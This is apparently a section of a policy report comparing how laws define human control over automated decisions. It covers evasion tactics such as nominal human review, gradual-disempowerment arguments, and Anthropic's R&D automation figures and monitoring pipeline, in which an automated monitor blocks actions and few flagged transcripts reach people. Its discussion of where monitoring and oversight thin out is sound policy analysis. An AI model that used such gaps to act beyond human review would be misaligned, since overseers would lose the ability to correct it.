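| California | List of significant decisions | Replaces or "substantially replaces" a human decision | Proper review takes the tool outside the rules | The business | Starts in January 2027 |
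| Insurance denials | Medical necessity | Varies by state | A competent clinician decides | The insurer | Lawsuits pending |

In every row, the organisation that wants to use the machine or, under the AI Act, to supply it first decides whether the rule applies. This is hard to avoid, because outsiders rarely know enough about the software to decide, but it also leaves them with little evidence of compliance. Much of what they know comes from people who lost something and went to court, such as the Uber drivers and the German loan applicant, or from leaked documents, as with Cigna. If software moves someone to a slower queue or offers them a more expensive loan, they have no refusal to contest and may never find out. The known violations are therefore mostly sudden, visible harms, and someone who drafts a rule using only those cases will probably miss the gradual ones.

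### Five ways around a definition

An organisation can add a human reviewer in name only, as Cigna allegedly did when its doctors signed denials in batches. This avoids real human control if the control standard accepts a signature, or if adding any human step puts the decision below the influence threshold.

A New York employer, for example, can also keep the machine's influence just below the threshold by merging three interviewers' ratings into one criterion, without changing any applicant's total.

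A third method is to let an earlier score largely determine the outcome, leaving the official decision-maker little to decide. SCHUFA's credit score is the clearest example. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI advice in organisations, explains the problem using the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority belongs to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can therefore gain real authority even though managers still sign the decisions.

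Where the law has exemptions, a firm can claim one for itself. A bank might call its credit model a fraud detector, or a software provider might describe a tool that ranks applicants as merely preparatory. Canadian departments can do something similar by giving favourable answers in the questionnaire.

Finally, officials can narrow a term after the legislature or treaty conference has adopted it. New York City's department reduced "substantially assist" to three situations, and American government lawyers redefined "severe pain" in a memorandum on torture. Organisations that benefit from the narrower meaning then don't have to evade the rule. Opponents can at least contest the new wording if it is public, but they could not do so with the memorandum until it leaked.

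| Drafting technique | Most vulnerable to | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bright line | A human in name; a decision moved earlier | It covers one act, so a machine can settle the matter before that act |
| Domain list | A claimed exemption; later narrowing | The supplier or user describes its own software, and officials can redraw an entry |
| Effects test | A decision moved earlier; harm split into small parts | A score has no visible effect until somebody acts on it |
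| Impact score | Favourable answers by the user | The organisation usually grades itself |
| Process standard | A human in name; later narrowing | Somebody has to interpret words such as "meaningful" |

A drafter can attach a threshold to any of these techniques, so they all carry the risk that someone will keep a system's influence below that threshold. Canada avoids most of this risk by covering any system that supports a decision.

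The consequences of faking a review also depend on whether the rule treats review as an exemption or a duty. In California, and in practice under Article 22, proper human review exempts a decision from the rule, so a company that convinces a regulator its fake reviews are genuine also escapes the duties to notify and explain. Under California's physician rule, review is a duty, so an insurer that fakes it breaks the rule and still has its other obligations. Treating review as a duty is safer when outsiders can't inspect it, but companies then lose the exemption as a reason to review carefully.

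### Five decisions under six rules

The next table applies six of the rules to five decisions, regardless of the country where each decision takes place, but keeps the rules' other limits. It leaves out the nuclear promises, New York City's law and the physician rules because none of the five decisions concerns a nuclear weapon, a job or medical treatment.

| Decision | Article 22 | EU AI Act | Canada | Colorado | California | Geneva text |
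| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A welfare agency stops a benefit after a fraud flag | Probably covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| An officer orders a strike from a machine-made target list | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A lender refuses a loan after buying a credit score | Covered if it draws strongly on the score | Covered | Not covered | Covered if the score affects the result | Covered unless someone reviews it properly | Not covered |
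| An AI agent places a company's orders | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| An AI system chooses experiments in AI development | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The three rules that cover the benefit require different things. Under Article 22, a clerk's 20-second confirmation probably leaves the decision automated, so the agency needs a law with suitable safeguards or another legal ground. The AI Act requires only that the clerk be able to understand and override the flag. In Canada the requirement depends on the score, and an agency that rates the harm as moderate and reversible might reach Level II, where the system can stop payments by itself. Colorado's act leaves out governments, and California's regulations bind only businesses.

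In the strike case, suppose software lists 200 targets and an officer picks 30. The Geneva definition doesn't cover the software because it can't attack anything, and the European laws largely leave out military activity. The laws of war still require the officer to verify the targets, but they would require the same if a colleague had drawn up the list. Of the nuclear and military promises, only the loosest plainly covers the officer's choice. It is the Trump–Xi understanding that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions, as Bessent described it, and the officer's click would satisfy it.

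The rules differ most on the credit score, because they focus on different people. If lenders rely heavily on the score, Article 22 treats the credit agency as having made a decision. The AI Act regulates the software that produced the score, even if a loan officer later considers the application carefully. Colorado's rule depends on whether the score affected the refusal, while California's depends mainly on what the loan officer did with the score (if the state's privacy law applies to the lender's data at all). An applicant who wants to know why she was refused might therefore have to ask the agency in one place and the lender in another.

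The fourth decision is an ordinary commercial one. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on supply chains, describes a progressive transfer of decision authority from people to AI agents at several stages of a decision, not just its execution. Suppose a company's agent replaces a parts maker that depends on the company for 60 per cent of its sales, and the parts maker dismisses 40 workers. The agent made no decision about those workers, and purchasing isn't on the EU's list. A supplier who was a sole trader might try to use Article 22, but a company could not.

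An effects test that starts from one affected person will miss an AI system's choice of experiments, however large the consequences, because here too nobody applies for anything or is refused. These choices affect what later AI systems can do, and AI systems may already be taking over more of them from researchers. According to a summary by gentic.news, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compared models' choices of the next step in research sessions with those of human researchers. The best model's choice was better than the researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The summary describes judgement about which problems matter as the researchers' remaining advantage.

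### Small decisions with large totals

The purchasing agent also shows how a limit applied to each decision separately can leave a large total without human review. If the agent places 400 orders a day at £500 each, it spends £50 million over 250 working days. At a company that requires a manager's approval only for orders above £10,000, none of these orders would need it.

Rules that cover a whole system, such as the AI Act and Canada's directive, avoid part of this problem because an assessor can consider everything the system does. But assessors still examine each system separately, and many organisations may use the same model. Suppose a parts maker has 50 customers and each has a 10 per cent chance of dropping it next month. If the customers decide independently, the chance that at least 25 leave is about one in a trillion. If all 50 follow the same model and it gives them the same answer,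 the chance that all 50 leave is 10 per cent. Each customer would be making an ordinary purchasing decision and could not see the danger from its own records.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) take this reasoning much further in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI system seizing it. Machines would become more competitive than people in work, decision-making, art and even companionship, and institutions would replace people one function at a time. In their account, governments now have to take some account of what people want because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies have to because they need workers and customers. If machines fill most of these roles, that pressure weakens, and the authors think the loss of control could become permanent. A human-authority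 norm that covers only serious individual decisions could hold throughout this process without stopping it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat society as too passive. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the risks worse but leave out feedback that would slow them, such as political conflict and organised resistance. He expects the anticipation of advanced AI to provoke upheaval before the technology itself does. The cases partly support him, since drivers sued Uber and California passed a law after the reporting on Cigna. But the people harmed in those cases could point to a lost job or an unpaid bill. A slow fall in the share of decisions people make gives nobody in particular a reason to sue, so resistance may come late, although mass unemployment would presumably provoke it.

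Other critics think people could ask AI advisers to warn them if an arrangement would make them lose their influence. That would help if the advisers were honest and their users could afford to act on the advice, but a company that kept its human buyers might lose business to one that didn't. A related reply is that people could live on shares or on taxes paid by AI companies after machines replaced their labour, but they would then need enough political power to keep that income.

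Some critics expect power to concentrate in a few people rather than in machines. Drafters can't prevent this with a human-authority norm, because a human may still make every important decision when one executive directs a million AI agents.

### Share, reversibility and power over other decisions

A drafter could cover such totals by measuring the share of decisions that machines make, but the result depends on whether she counts decisions or money spent. Suppose an agent places 10,000 orders of £10 and a manager places ten orders of £100,000. The agent made 99.9 per cent of the decisions but spent 9 per cent of the money.

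Many decisions are also partly a machine's and partly a person's. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) represents this with a weight α between 0 and 1:

executed decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation.

The reference comes from a process that the organisation has validated separately. If the AI recommends ordering 1,000 units, the reference is 600 and the weight on the AI's recommendation, α, is 0.7, the company orders 880. A regulator could then limit the average α across all orders, with larger orders by value counting for more. This works for quantities but not for yes-or-no decisions, because a company can't cancel 70 per cent of a supplier's contract. The weight also means little if another AI model produced the reference figure.

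Reversibility is a better test for some of the five decisions. A strike cannot be undone, but a lender can reconsider a refusal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems might cause catastrophic harm, recommends checks before irreversible actions and adds that reviewers need information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. A drafter should also consider how long a decision stays reversible, because an agency can restore a benefit next month, but by then a family may have lost its home.

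Delegation can become hard to reverse even when each decision remains easy to undo. A company can cancel any order its agent places this week, but if it has dismissed all its buyers and nobody remembers how to choose a supplier, it can't easily take purchasing back from the agent. A rule could address this by requiring the company to keep enough trained staff to run purchasing without the agent, and to practise doing so. This would cost money every year for an emergency that might never come, so it makes more sense for a hospital or a power grid than for a stationery shop.

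A drafter could instead look for decisions that control other decisions. Suppose an AI system ranks 200 possible experiments and a researcher chooses five from the top 20. The system has ruled out 180 experiments before anyone considered them. The ranking might take up a tiny share of the project's time or money, yet it limited all the work that followed. This test identifies real authority better than counting does. It is also the hardest to enforce, because an inspector would have to learn how the work was organised and what people would have chosen without the ranking.

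### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, a measure of aggregate share, on 17 September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index, which uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. At AL0 no AI is involved. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it works without any human in the loop.

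Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic derived these figures by using its own models to rate internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk and that there is no standard method.

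The result depends heavily on where the boundary between the two levels falls. About 64 per cent of the work must have been at AL3, so if the raters had rated a tenth of that work one level higher, the headline figure would have been about 32 per cent. If the method stayed the same, the increase since February is stronger evidence than the August figure alone, because a constant bias would have affected both months.

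The index also doesn't show which work Claude led. People would have kept most of the authority if Claude led a quarter of the coding while they chose every experiment, but they might have kept much less if its 26 per cent included choosing experiments. Nominal review could satisfy "supervises" as easily as it could any term in the laws. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies the management idea of a span of control to the number of agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. If 3,000 employees had shared them equally, each would have had ten agents and 48 minutes per agent in an eight-hour day.

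Anthropic relied on software for most of the checking. An automated monitor examined every action before the agents could carry it out, and blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. After the work was done, a second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of these reached a person. Business Today reports that one or two in every 1,000 transcripts were flagged, which implies that a person saw about one in every one or two million through this route. Employees also saw what agents did in their own projects, so the share that people read was higher. Still, human authority at this scale depends heavily on whether the software selects the right 50 cases.

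METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks. It found that human researchers were still in control and that much of the acceleration came from AI used as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. But speed doesn't measure authority, since researchers could work much faster while making every important choice themselves, or hand those choices to a machine without gaining any speed.

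Anthropic attaches no duty to the 26 per cent figure, but it does have a threshold based on speed. According to Rodriguez, the company plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring by the time its AI enables two years of progress in one. In August it judged that its models had not reached that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May METR (2026) had found that an earlier company report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with a small sample. An aggregate threshold can therefore have the same weakness as New York's hiring law, since the organisation itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

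Outside review only partly solves this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That is a serious reason not to publish them, but it doesn't justify withholding them from a regulator bound to secrecy. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own employees', according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

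A law could require measures that are easier to audit. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose several, including how AI companies divide research spending between capital and labour and how researchers spend their time. Spending is easier for accountants to check than who "led" a task, although the capital share would also rise if chips became more expensive, even without more automation. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. Mandatory reporting would at least provide regular figures that could be compared between companies.

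### Combining a bright line with a broader standard

The EU's platform-work directive, the AI Act and the ICRC's proposal on autonomous weapons each set one or two bright-line rules within a broader standard. The rules protect against the worst outcomes, and the standard covers cases the drafters could not list.

A combined law for the five decisions might have these parts:

1. A person must examine the evidence before a machine's output can stop a subsistence payment or start an attack on people.
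2. For other decisions that seriously affect someone, and that a machine makes or supports, the person affected receives notice, an explanation and human review on request.
3. An organisation that gives machines more than a set share of an important function, or control over which options people see, must report it and show that its staff could take over.
4. A public body can extend the lists of reserved decisions and important functions.

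The first part would delay the welfare agency's action until a clerk had read each file. At ten minutes per claim, one clerk would take about a month to read all 1,000. During that month, the agency would pay €600 to each of the 900 people flagged correctly, or about €540,000 to people who weren't entitled to it, though it might recover some of the money. Five clerks could finish in less than a week and prevent most of that loss. The 100 people flagged wrongly would keep receiving their money in the meantime, and most of them would never lose it if the clerks read carefully.

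The officer with the target list would also have to examine evidence for each target. That would close the gap in the Geneva definition only if somebody checked the officer's review, perhaps by planting wrong targets in exercises. Armies would resist outside inspection, so this part would probably work better for benefits than for strikes. If the law gave duties to both the agency and the lender, the second part would cover the credit score without anyone having to decide which of them made the decision.

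The orders and the experiments would come under the third part, which is the least tested. A company could divide its purchasing among subsidiaries to keep each one below the threshold, so the law would have to count related companies' purchases together. Setting the threshold would also be largely guesswork at first, so a low threshold that triggers only reporting seems sensible until regulators have figures from enough organisations to justify stronger duties.

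The body that updates the lists could weaken the arrangement, as New York City's department did when it narrowed the hiring law. If that body can add uses only within fixed fields, like the European Commission under the AI Act, it can't respond to a use outside those fields. A better arrangement would let an independent body add any decision that meets a general test of harm, but let only the legislature remove decisions that the legislature had listed.

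If additions were permanent, the list would keep growing, and it would still cover decisions that machines had since learned to make well. The law could make each addition expire after three years unless the legislature confirmed it. Companies would then lobby at every renewal, but they would have to do so in public. The body could use the three years to collect evidence on how often human reviewers corrected the machine.
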